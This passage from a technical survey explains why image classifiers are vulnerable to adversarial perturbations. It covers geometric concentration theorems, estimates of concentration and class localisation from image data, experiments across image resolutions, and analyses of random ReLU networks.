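Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this property to relate a classifier's error rate to the distance to its errors. Their classifier has to tell whether an input lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. A rule that compares the input's length with a number between 1 and 1.3 does this perfectly.

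Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. To keep these errors as far as possible from a typical point, it should gather them all in a cap around one pole, where the first coordinate exceeds a/√d. The cap has the right size if a = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it has to move about a/√d to reach the cap. Any other arrangement of the errors brings them closer on average, which gives

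average distance to an error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d.

With errors on 1% of the sphere, the limit is 2.33/√d, or 0.10 for d = 500. Better accuracy raises it only slowly.

| Share of errors | Limit for d = 500 | Limit for d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.30 | 0.017 |

With d = 500, the classifier can make at most about one error in 100 billion for the average distance to the nearest error to match the gap of 0.3 between the spheres.

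Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new random points. They then searched for errors by following the gradient along the sphere, so that every perturbed point kept its true label. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. If the network's true error rate was about one in 10 million, the theorem limits the average distance to at most 0.23, so the errors were only slightly closer than that error rate required.

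They repeated the measurement on 60 networks of three designs, trained on anything from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the theoretical maximum. On this task, then, a better design could be only slightly more robust unless it also made fewer errors.

One of the three designs shows how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have errors near every point. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, the set where w₁z₁² + … + w_dz_d² = 1, with z a rotated copy of the input. The classifier is perfect only if every weight lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights were outside this range, but the classifier made no errors on 20 million random points. For a random point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average weight and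 the mistakes in the weights cancel. An attacker can undo this by moving the point towards the axes whose weights are above 1.

With unlimited data, the same design learned 500 correct weights and had no errors. The theorem therefore allows a perfect classifier but rules out one whose few errors are far from most inputs. Even that conclusion depends on the geometry of the sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial 1% error set at an average distance of 6.59 from the inputs, while the errors of an ordinary trained network with a 0.7% error rate were at an average distance of only 1.3.

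### Any concentrated distribution

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the argument needs neither a sphere nor an exact isoperimetric inequality. Let ε be the probability that the classifier gets an input wrong. If ε is greater than α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. If the attacker can move inputs a further b₂, all but a fraction of at most α(b₂) are within reach of an error.

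The proof of the first step is by contradiction. Let S be the set of inputs farther than b₁ from every error, and suppose that S has probability at least one half. The inputs farther than b₁ from S then have probability at most α(b₁), which is less than ε. Since the errors have probability ε, at least one of them lies within b₁ of a point in S. This contradicts the definition of S, so S must have probability below one half. The inputs within b₁ of an error therefore have probability above one half, and expanding that set by b₂ gives the second step.

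For the sphere with d = 500 and 1% errors, the explicit bound above gives b₁ = b₂ = 0.13, so a perturbation of length 0.26 reaches an error from 99% of points. The exact calculation with caps gives 0.21. The general argument gives a length about a quarter larger, but it also covers normal distributions, evenly filled cubes and balls, random permutations and random rotations. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies an inequality for rotations to convolutional networks with random weights.

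It also covers lists of d independent features when the budget limits how many of them may change. Michel Talagrand proved that if a set of inputs has probability ε, the inputs more than b changes away from it have probability at most exp(−b²/d)/ε. With 10,000 independent features and a 1% error rate, changing 304 features, or about 3% of them, is enough to cause errors on at least 99% of inputs. The features can have any distributions, but they must be independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

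Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that E can be any undesirable set, because the proof uses only its probability. For example, E could be the set of inputs that the classifier assigns one particular label. This choice is useful when an attacker wants to choose the new label.

### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, applied the geometry of normal distributions to images. They assume that a generator turns a vector z of q independent standard normal numbers into an image g(z), as many image-making networks do. They also assume that the generator is smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

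Suppose that no label covers more than half of the images. For any given label, the vectors whose images get some other label then have probability at least one half, so almost every vector lies a short step from one of them. The generator turns this short step into a small change in the image. Adding up over all labels gives

P(some perturbation of length η or less changes the label) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

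For η = 2L, the right-hand side is 83%. A typical z has length √q, so if the images are scaled to the same typical length, a perturbation of size 2L is 2L/√q of the length of a typical image. With L = 1, this is 20% for q = 100 and 2% for q = 10,000. The relevant dimension is q, the number of random inputs to the generator, and the number of pixels does not appear in the bound.

Having more labels increases vulnerability. When η = L and the labels are equally common, the general form of the theorem gives 68% for two labels and 89% for ten.

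Unlike the two previous results, this theorem does not assume that the classifier makes errors, so it applies to perfect classifiers too. The altered image is also one that the generator can produce, so if a perfect classifier gives it a different label, its true class has changed. A person who labels images is also a classifier, so Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if only large changes can fool people, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. The theorem may therefore be more informative about which generators are realistic than about the weaknesses of classifiers.

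The shape of a classifier's boundary affects how far its vulnerability exceeds this minimum. The classifier is least vulnerable when the boundary is flat in the space of the vectors z. With two equal classes, a step of 0.05 can then cross the boundary for 4% of vectors. If the classes alternate like the squares of a checkerboard with sides of length 1, and q = 100, a step of 0.05 can cross it for at least 99% of vectors.

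Fawzi and colleagues compared the theorem with trained networks, using generators with q = 100. For photographs of house numbers, the theorem guarantees that at least a quarter of images have a perturbation no longer than 36% of the average image's length. In their most robust network, the measured length for that quarter was 1.4%. For CIFAR-10, the limit was 10%, against 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for one trained on attacked images. The measured perturbations were thus 26 to 500 times shorter than the theorem's limits. Fawzi and colleagues think their estimate of the generator's smoothness may be too cautious, which would account for some of the gap. But the geometry in this theorem does not explain why the perturbations are so small.

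### The unit cube

Shafahi and colleagues do without a generator. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image with d values is a point in the d-dimensional unit cube. Their theorem has two conditions. The region of the cube that gets the label of the class in question must fill no more than half of the cube, which can fail for at most one label. The probability density of the class must also be at most U everywhere. For a random input from that class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that a perturbation of l2 length e or less would make it do so, is then at least

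1 − U · exp(−πe²)/(2πe).

The theorem as originally printed has 2π in place of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected it from the proof.

The proof carries the result for normal distributions over to the cube. Replacing each coordinate z of a normal vector with the normal probability Φ(z) turns the normal distribution into a uniform distribution over the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so this map multiplies distances by at most that amount. Normal vectors within √(2π)e of each other, or about 2.5e, therefore land within e of each other in the cube. The part of the cube with other labels fills at least half of it, so expanding that part by e fills at least Φ(√(2π)e) of the cube. The volume left outside the expansion is at most exp(−πe²)/(2πe), and a class with density at most U has at most U times that probability there.

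For e = 1 and U = 1, the bound is 1 − 0.043/6.28, or 99.3%. The bound does not contain d, but as d grows, a perturbation of fixed l2 length can change each value less on average.

The density limit U is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the class fills the whole cube evenly. If every class did so, they would overlap completely and no classifier could tell them apart. If ten classes instead each fill their own tenth of the cube evenly, U is 10 and a perfect classifier exists, but the theorem still guarantees that at least 93% of inputs are vulnerable at e = 1. As with the generator, crossing a perfect classifier's boundary changes the true class. The theorem therefore shows that the classes lie close together, without implying that the classifier has made a mistake.

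If a class uses only half the range of every pixel value, it fills a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the cube and U is at least 2ᵈ. For large d, the bound is then negative until e²/d reaches about (ln 2)/π, or 0.22. This corresponds to a typical change of 0.47 per pixel value, almost half the full range, and raising the dimension does not reduce it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how tightly packed each class of real images is, which the theorem cannot establish.

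The choice of norm matters too, because high dimension alone does not force vulnerability under an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the one researchers most often use. Under this budget, the proof guarantees only that a set filling half of the cube expands to 53% of it. This is nearly the best possible guarantee. A classifier that checks whether one particular pixel value is below 0.5 splits the cube in half, and changing each value by up to 8/255 can flip its output only if the chosen pixel is already within 8/255 of 0.5. That is true of about 6% of inputs if they are spread evenly over the cube.

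Dai and Gifford avoid U by counting every possible digital image equally. If a class contains at most half of all possible images, changing about 630 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image is enough to move at least 99% of the class's images out of it. No limit that holds for all classifiers can be much lower, because a classifier that simply adds up the brightness requires that many changes, to within a constant factor. The result applies to any way of labelling images, including by a person. But almost all possible images look like static, so the 99% need not include any photographs.

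### Can an attacker choose the new label?

These theorems cover attacks that move an input away from its correct label, but not attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. The chosen label may cover only a small part of the cube, so the argument about sets with at least half the volume does not apply directly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case in 2026, using the same two-step expansion as the proof for concentrated distributions.

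They assume that every label's region fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, and that V₀ does not shrink as d grows. Expanding the target region by a distance slightly greater than

e₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

makes it cover at least half of the cube. Expanding it by a further e leaves out at most exp(−πe²) of the volume. If the source class has density at most U, a random input from it is therefore within e + e₀ of the target region with probability at least 1 − U · exp(−πe²).

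The extra distance e₀ does not depend on d. With 1,000 regions of equal volume, it is 1.48. The theorem holds the typical change per value fixed, so e grows as √d and e₀ becomes negligible in comparison, though rather slowly. If that change is one grey level, e is 0.22 for d = 3,072, and adding e₀ makes the perturbation almost eight times as long. For d = 150,528, e is 1.52 and adding e₀ makes the perturbation about twice as long. It takes about 15 million values to bring e₀ down to 10% of e.

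Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that the condition on volume is reasonable because the average region fills 1/m of the cube when there are m labels, and because an accurate classifier must give each class some volume. The second reason is weak if real images occupy only a tiny part of the cube, since a classifier could then label every photograph correctly while giving nearly all of the remaining volume to a single label. If the smallest region shrinks exponentially with d, e₀ grows as √d as well, and the extra change needed per value does not shrink to zero.

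They also measured how much larger a perturbation must be to produce a chosen label, using three image collections at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each resolution, they found the mean squared error needed for a 90% success rate, with and without a chosen target. The table gives the ratio of the two errors, averaged over target labels, and the increase in l2 length calculated from the same measurements.

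| Images | Ratio at 64 × 64 | Ratio at 400 × 400 | Extra length at 64 × 64 | Extra length at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Dishes of food | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| AI-generated pictures, sorted by generator | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Forcing the classifier to output a chosen label never took a prohibitively larger perturbation than causing any error, and the ratio between the two sizes fell with increasing resolution for two of the three image collections. For the AI-generated pictures, the ratio fell to 2.3 at 128 by 128 pixels and then rose again. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise to perturbations so small at the highest resolutions that the ratios become unreliable.

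They also report that the difference in mean squared error shrinks consistently with resolution, but much of that decrease comes from dividing by a larger d. Measured in l2 length, the difference grew for two of the collections. The measurements are also not a close test of the theorem, because the theorem compares upper limits on the two kinds of perturbation, and the shortest perturbations that work may be much shorter than either limit.

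### Why the theorems do not produce a shared perturbation

All of these theorems show that most inputs x have a nearby point y in the error set or in the region of another label. The short perturbation y − x can be different for every x, so the theorems don't show that a universal perturbation exists, which would have to be the same vector for all of these inputs.

Sharper versions of the same proofs would not show whether a short shared perturbation exists, because they use the size of a region and ignore its shape. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution and there are two equally common classes. If a flat boundary separates them, one sufficiently long vector moves nearly all the inputs in one class across it, as in the two-ball model. If one class is instead the inside of a ball centred on the origin, the shortest way out for each of its inputs is straight outwards. In high dimensions,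 these directions are almost perpendicular for two random inputs, so a single vector has to be much longer to move most of the inputs out. The same theorem gives the same limit for both boundaries.

The one result that Fawzi and colleagues prove about shared perturbations is about sharing between classifiers rather than images. Suppose that two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, and that neither assigns any label to more than ½ − δ of images. Then the guaranteed probability that some perturbation of an image fools both is only 2δ lower than for one classifier. With δ = 1%, it falls from 83% to 81% at η = 2L. This helps explain why perturbations transfer between accurate networks, but the perturbation still depends on the image. Even if the same step in z changed the label of many images, it would generally change their pixels in different ways, because the generator is not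 linear.

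## Do real images meet the conditions of the geometric theorems?

The theorems in the last section assume either that the inputs are concentrated or that no class packs its probability into a very small volume. Measurements on image collections suggest that photographs don't meet these conditions well enough for the theorems to explain adversarial perturbations. Trained networks are still vulnerable, and at higher resolutions, smaller changes per pixel value can fool them.

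### Estimating concentration from samples

An attacker with budget b can cause an error on every input within b of the classifier's error region. If a classifier gets at least a share a of inputs wrong, its error rate under attack is therefore at least

h(a, b) = the smallest value of P(S expanded by b), over all S with P(S) ≥ a.

If h(0.05, b) is close to 1, every classifier with a 5% error rate is vulnerable on almost every input.

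For a sphere, h has a formula, but for photographs we must estimate it from samples, and simply counting the images in each candidate set can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose S consists of tiny dots around 5% of the images in the sample. A small expansion of S adds no other images, so h appears to be 5%. But S would contain practically no new photographs, so its true probability is close to zero.

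Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, avoided this problem by considering only sets S defined by simple shapes. For l-infinity budgets, S is everything outside a union of boxes, and for l2 budgets it is a union of balls. With few enough shapes and enough images, the share of sampled images in S is close to the true probability of S, and the same holds for the expansion of S. They proved that the estimate converges to the true h if the number of shapes T keeps growing and the sample contains at least T⁴ images.

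They searched for dense clusters of similar images, drew boxes around them, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then measured this region and its expansion on images not used in the search. The search may have missed a region with a smaller expansion, so each result is only an upper limit on h. A low result is enough to show that concentration does not force high vulnerability, but a high one may only reflect a poor search.

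On CIFAR-10, they found a region that held 5.94% of test images and grew to 18.13% when expanded by 8/255. They then looked for a larger region to match the error rate of a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on attacked images. The network misclassified 12.70% of unaltered images and 52.96% of attacked ones, while the matching region grew from 14.22% to only 29.21%. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.3, the gap was much smaller, with 10.70% for the network and 8.28% for the region. Concentration might therefore have accounted for most of the network's vulnerability on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.

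Even those estimates were too high. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces. A half-space is all the points on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose S contains every image whose average brightness is above some threshold. A change of at most 8/255 per value raises the average by at most 8/255, so only images already within 8/255 of the threshold can enter S. The paper's algorithm looks for directions in which images vary a lot compared with how far the attacker can move them.

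Prescott and colleagues first tested the method on normally distributed data with 784 dimensions, for which the true h is known. For a = 0.05 and a budget of one standard deviation per value, h is 25.95%. Half-spaces gave an estimate of 26.37%, and boxes gave 89.75%. The table compares the two methods on images.

| Images | Smallest allowed region | Budget per value | After expansion, boxes | After expansion, half-spaces |
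|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison does far better than Madry and colleagues' network, but it still misclassifies 24.7% of images under attack at 8/255. That error rate is about four times the half-space estimate, even though the model misclassifies only slightly more than 5% of unaltered images.

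The comparison has a weakness, because the error region that grows most slowly when expanded may be one that no sensible classifier would have. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two normally distributed classes. The slowest-growing region lies on the side of one class farthest from the other, where inputs are easiest to classify. Real classifiers mostly err near the boundary between the classes, where expanding the error region takes in more inputs.

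Zhang and Evans therefore required the error region to contain images that people find ambiguous. They scored each image by subtracting from 1 the share of people who chose its official label, then adding the share who chose the most popular alternative. An image officially labelled "cat" that 60% of people call a cat and 30% a dog scores 0.7. The errors of leading CIFAR-10 models had much higher average scores than random sets of images. When Zhang and Evans required similarly high scores in the error region, their estimates of the best achievable robustness fell well below the earlier estimates. So some of the remaining vulnerability may come from ambiguous images, which a measure that ignores labels cannot detect.

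### When can a robust classifier exist?

People recognise photographs after small changes, which would be impossible if the theorems ruled out robust classifiers for photographs. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what a distribution must be like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer depends on whether each class is localised, meaning that most of its probability lies in a very small volume. More exactly, a class is localised with exponent λ if some set S satisfies

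P(S) ≥ 1 − δ and Vol(S) ≤ C · exp(−λd),

where P is the probability within that class, δ is small and C is a constant.

Pal, Vidal and Sulam originally called this property concentration, but renamed it localisation in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. Data can have both properties. For example, points spread evenly over a small cube with sides of length ½ are strongly localised, because the small cube fills only 2⁻ᵈ of the d-dimensional unit cube. If we measure distance by the number of values changed, these points are also exactly as concentrated as points spread evenly over the whole unit cube, because shrinking the cube does not change how many values differ between two points.

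Pal and colleagues prove that robustness requires localisation. If all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and a classifier's error rate is at most δ even when an attacker can move each input by r, then at least one class is localised with exponent r. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to this class. Only inputs at least r inside A's border are safe from the attacker. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about the volumes of combined sets, these inputs fill at most (1 − r)ᵈ of A, which is about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ for r = 0.01 and d = 3,072. Almost all of a high-dimensional region's volume lies close to its border, so a robust class has to fit into the tiny remainder.

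The proof also assumes that the data stay at least r away from the surface of the ball, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. It confines the data to an inner ball that fills only (1 − r)ᵈ of the whole ball's volume, so every class is localised at that rate before we consider any classifier. The assumption also fits photographs poorly, because many of their pixels are fully black or white, which puts the images on the border of the cube.

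The cube bound from the last section gives a similar condition without this assumption. If other labels fill at least half of the cube, the inputs of a class that are robust to a mean squared error of γ fill at most exp(−πdγ)/(2π√(dγ)) of it. A robust class must therefore fit almost entirely into that volume, so its exponent must be at least about πγ. For CIFAR-10 and an l2 length of 1.74, the largest that 8/255 allows, πγ is only 0.003, and the class must fit into about seven millionths of the cube.

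Localisation alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. An input from class k must lie in that class's set Sₖ with probability at least 1 − δ, and within 2r of another class's set with probability at most τ. Under these conditions, a classifier exists whose error rate under attacks of length r is at most δ + τ.

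The classifier assigns label k to every point within r of Sₖ that is not within r of another class's set, and labels all remaining points arbitrarily. If an input lies in Sₖ and more than 2r from every other set, a perturbation of length r leaves it within r of Sₖ and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same. At most a fraction δ + τ of inputs fail one of these conditions. Pal and colleagues (2024) show that the same argument works for any measure of distance.

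This proof does not use the volumes of the sets. Volume matters indirectly, because in high dimensions two sets that each fill a sizeable share of the cube must be close together compared with the distances between typical points. But sets with small volume can also be close together. Suppose class 1 is spread over the thin slab where x₁ is almost zero, and class 2 over the slab where x₂ is almost zero, with every other coordinate between −1 and 1. The slabs cross however thin they are. An input from class 1 is within 2r of the other slab if x₂ is between about −2r and 2r, which has probability 2r. With r = 0.05, the theorem guarantees an error rate under attack of at most about 10%, in any dimension.

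The conditions are harder to check on real data. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* that the theorem gives no method for finding the sets or estimating their parameters. They give explicit conditions for normally distributed classes, using an ellipsoid around each class's mean as its set.

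A classifier can be robust even when the classes are closer together than these conditions require. Take two classes that follow round normal distributions in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value, and let r = 0.1. If each ball contains 99% of its class and τ = 1%, the means must be about 0.56 apart. A flat boundary halfway between the classes achieves the same 2% error rate under attack when the means are only 0.24 apart. For real images, Emmanouilidis and colleagues first pass each picture through a pretrained network, whose outputs only need to approximately follow normal distributions. Their guaranteed robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is competitive with other methods, but this does not show that the pixels themselves meet the separation condition.

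### How much volume do image classes fill?

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation on their three image collections at several resolutions. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes, and ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators. They shrank large originals to each resolution, so the subject matter stayed the same while d changed.

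To estimate the volume of a class, they first found its principal components. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then drew the smallest box with sides along these directions that contained every image of the class, and multiplied its side lengths to get its volume. The exponent is

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d,

so e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the side lengths. For comparison, the whole cube has sides of length 1.

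| Images | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, whole collection | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, whole collection | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, whole collection | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

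For VegSeed, the average side length falls from 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.054 at 96 by 96, so the volume of a typical class falls from about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube to about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁰⁰. This is probably because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases, which leaves very little variation in most directions. If the images were enlarged by copying each pixel, the copies would be identical and every class would have zero volume, but the classes would be no easier to tell apart.

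Most of this localisation is common to all images in a collection. At 96 by 96 pixels, the box for an average VegSeed class is 55% as wide per direction as the box for the whole collection. For ResynthDB, the figure is 79%. The boxes of different classes may also overlap, so these measurements do not test the separation condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that checking it on real images is generally intractable.

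The exact exponents are uncertain. With fewer images than dimensions, the box has no width in some directions, so its volume is zero. A VegSeed class has only 300 photographs, while d is 27,648 at 96 by 96 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore generated at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not as a faithful sample of the class. New photographs of the same seeds could easily fall outside the box, in which case the true volume is larger. But a box that must contain every image may be much larger than the smallest set that contains most of them.

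The box is also too narrow in many directions because there are barely more images than dimensions. If the 30,000 images were independent draws from a normal distribution, this effect alone would add about 0.39 to the exponent at 96 by 96 pixels and 0.03 at 32 by 32. That would account for about a sixth of the increase for VegSeed. But the images are altered copies of 300 photographs, so they are far from independent and the real effect could be larger.

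### Why the cube bound becomes empty

These errors would have to be enormous to rescue the cube bound. If all of a class's probability lies in a box of volume exp(−λd), its density must reach at least exp(λd) somewhere. Putting this smallest possible value of U into the bound gives

P(already wrong or vulnerable) ≥ 1 − exp(−d(πγ − λ))/(2π√(dγ)).

In high dimensions, the right-hand side is positive only if πγ is at least about as large as λ. For VegSeed at 64 by 64 pixels, λ is 1.82 and d is 12,288. Perturbations needed a mean squared error of 0.000667 to reach a 90% success rate against the most robust network that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained for these images, so πγ is only 0.0021. The lower bound on the probability is then 1 minus a number with about 9,700 digits, so it guarantees nothing. Even if the true exponent were a hundred times smaller than 1.82, it would still exceed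 πγ.

The same comparison shows that these classes satisfy the necessary condition for robustness by a wide margin, to the extent that the boxes are reliable. The geometric theorems therefore neither predict that networks will be vulnerable on these images nor establish that a robust classifier exists.

### What happens as resolution increases?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks on images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used four designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a frozen CLIP image encoder with a small trainable classifier on top. For each image collection and resolution, they tested every design with no defence, with training on attacked images, with JPEG compression of the input, and with denoising of the input.

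They attacked each network by following its gradient in small steps until the label changed. They then recorded the mean squared error that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes, with l2 lengths calculated from the mean squared errors.

| Images | Mean squared error, 64 × 64 | Mean squared error, 400 × 400 | Fall | l2 length, 64 × 64 | l2 length, 400 × 400 |
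|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15-fold | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| Food-30 | 0.000315 | 0.0000566 | 6-fold | 1.97 | 5.21 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.00000328 | 22-fold | 0.93 | 1.25 |

For VegSeed, the typical change per value fell from 6.6 grey levels to 1.7. But a 400 by 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 by 64 image, so the mean squared error would have to fall 39-fold to keep the perturbation's l2 length constant. It fell by less than that in all three collections, and the l2 length therefore increased by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7.

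"Easier in high dimension" thus means that the attacker can change each value less, which makes the change harder to see, not that the images lie closer to the boundary in l2 distance. The l2 norm of the images also grows as values are added, by a factor of about √39, or 6.25. Relative to that norm, the perturbations became between 2.4 and 4.7 times smaller.

The pattern varies between networks. On Food-30, the l2 length increased for all 16 combinations of design and defence. On ResynthDB, it fell for seven of them. For the MobileNet trained on attacked images, it fell from 0.93 to 0.32, so that network's boundary appears to have moved closer by either measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger for tasks that depend on faint cues, such as identifying an image generator.

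Some of the trend may come from how the perturbations were measured and compared. The attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest perturbation that works, and it may come closer to the true minimum at some resolutions than at others. Choosing the network with the largest measured perturbation also favours networks on which the attack performed badly. In VegSeed, the most robust design changed from EfficientNet at 64 by 64 pixels to ResNet-50 at all larger sizes. The mean squared error fell almost 7-fold between the two smallest sizes, but only 2.3-fold from 128 by 128 to 400 by 400. Food-30 gives a cleaner comparison, because a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images was the most robust network at every size. The CLIP networks resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so resolution changes the number of values the attacker can alter but not the number the network processes.

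Higher resolution does not by itself reduce the change per value needed to fool a classifier. For example, a classifier can average each 4 by 4 block of pixels in a 256 by 256 image and pass the resulting 64 by 64 image to a network trained at that size. To fool this combined classifier, an attacker has to change the block averages as much as they would have to change the pixels of the small image. The smallest change that does this shifts all 16 pixels in a block equally, so the attack needs the same mean squared error as on the small image. If the network handles averaged images as well as the interpolated ones it was trained on, the combined classifier is as robust per value as the network alone.

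For VegSeed, this classifier would withstand about nine times the mean squared error that fooled the most robust network trained directly on 256-by-256-pixel images. It would lose some accuracy, because networks trained on smaller images usually classified fewer unaltered images correctly. But its robustness shows that the networks trained at higher resolution were more fragile per pixel value than the number of dimensions required.

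## Why do neural networks become vulnerable when a robust classifier may exist?

Neural networks are vulnerable even before training. Whatever the inputs look like, a network with random weights typically changes its answer when an input is moved by about 1/√d of its length, where d is the input dimension. Training could correct this, but in a setting simple enough for a proof, gradient methods produce a fragile network even though a robust one fits the same data. Recent measurements also link the fragility of trained image classifiers to the shape of the regions they assign to each class, though it is hard to tell which causes which.

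### A network with random weights

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the result. A common activation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Before training, designers give the network random weights, scaled so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer.

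Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, analysed a network with one hidden layer of h neurons:

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_hψ(w_h·x)) / √h.

Here ψ is the activation and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The entries of each wᵢ follow a normal distribution with variance 1/d, so wᵢ has a length of about 1. The label is the sign of f. Suppose the input has length √d, so its values have a typical size of 1.

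The score is typically about 0.71 in size, whatever d and h are. Each wᵢ·x has variance 1, and ReLU sets the negative half of its values to zero, so the mean square of a neuron's output is ½. Because the signs aᵢ are random, the h terms partly cancel, and their sum is about √(h/2) in size. Dividing by √h gives 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The gradient's length is also typically about 0.71. A neuron contributes aᵢwᵢ/√h to the gradient if wᵢ·x is positive and nothing otherwise. About half of the neurons contribute, and their vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the gradient's squared length is about ½. If the score were exactly linear, the margin would be the size of the score divided by the gradient's length, which is typically about 1, while the input has length √d. For an input of any other length, the score is about 0.71‖x‖/√d and the gradient keeps the same length, so the margin is about ‖x‖/√d.

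This is 1.8% of the input's length for CIFAR-10 and 0.26% for ImageNet. The average perturbations that DeepFool found on two trained ImageNet networks were 0.27% and 0.19% of the image's length, close to the rule's 0.26%. The agreement may be partly luck, because those networks have 1,000 labels and their weights are no longer random. For handwritten digits, the rule gives 3.6%, well below the measured 11% and 20%.

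The score also has to stay nearly linear over a step of this size. With ReLU, the gradient changes only when a neuron switches on or off. A step of length 1 turns the input by at most about 1/√d radians, and a neuron with random weights wᵢ switches between two inputs with probability equal to the angle between them divided by π. For d = 3,072, this probability is at most about 0.6%. Switching 0.6% of the neurons changes the gradient by about a tenth of its length, so the linear estimate is good. This calculation assumes the step is fixed in advance, but an attacker chooses it using the weights. The proofs therefore have to cover every possible step of that length, which is why they need conditions on the network's width.

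### How wide and how deep?

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first theorem of this kind. It covers networks with a fixed number of layers, each a vanishing fraction of the width of the one before. They showed that the gradient can't become small anywhere near a typical input, so following it for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, almost always changes the sign of the output.

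Bubeck and colleagues extended this to wide hidden layers and showed that a single gradient step is enough. For ReLU, their theorem requires a width between roughly d(log d)² and exp(d^0.24) neurons, up to unspecified constants. If those constants were 1, no width would satisfy both conditions for d = 3,072. But in their simulations, which allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, the sign of the output changed in all 10,000 trials once d and the width both exceeded 50, and the average step needed stayed about the same as d grew. So the effect seems to appear in much smaller networks than the theorem covers. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) later removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much broader range of activations.

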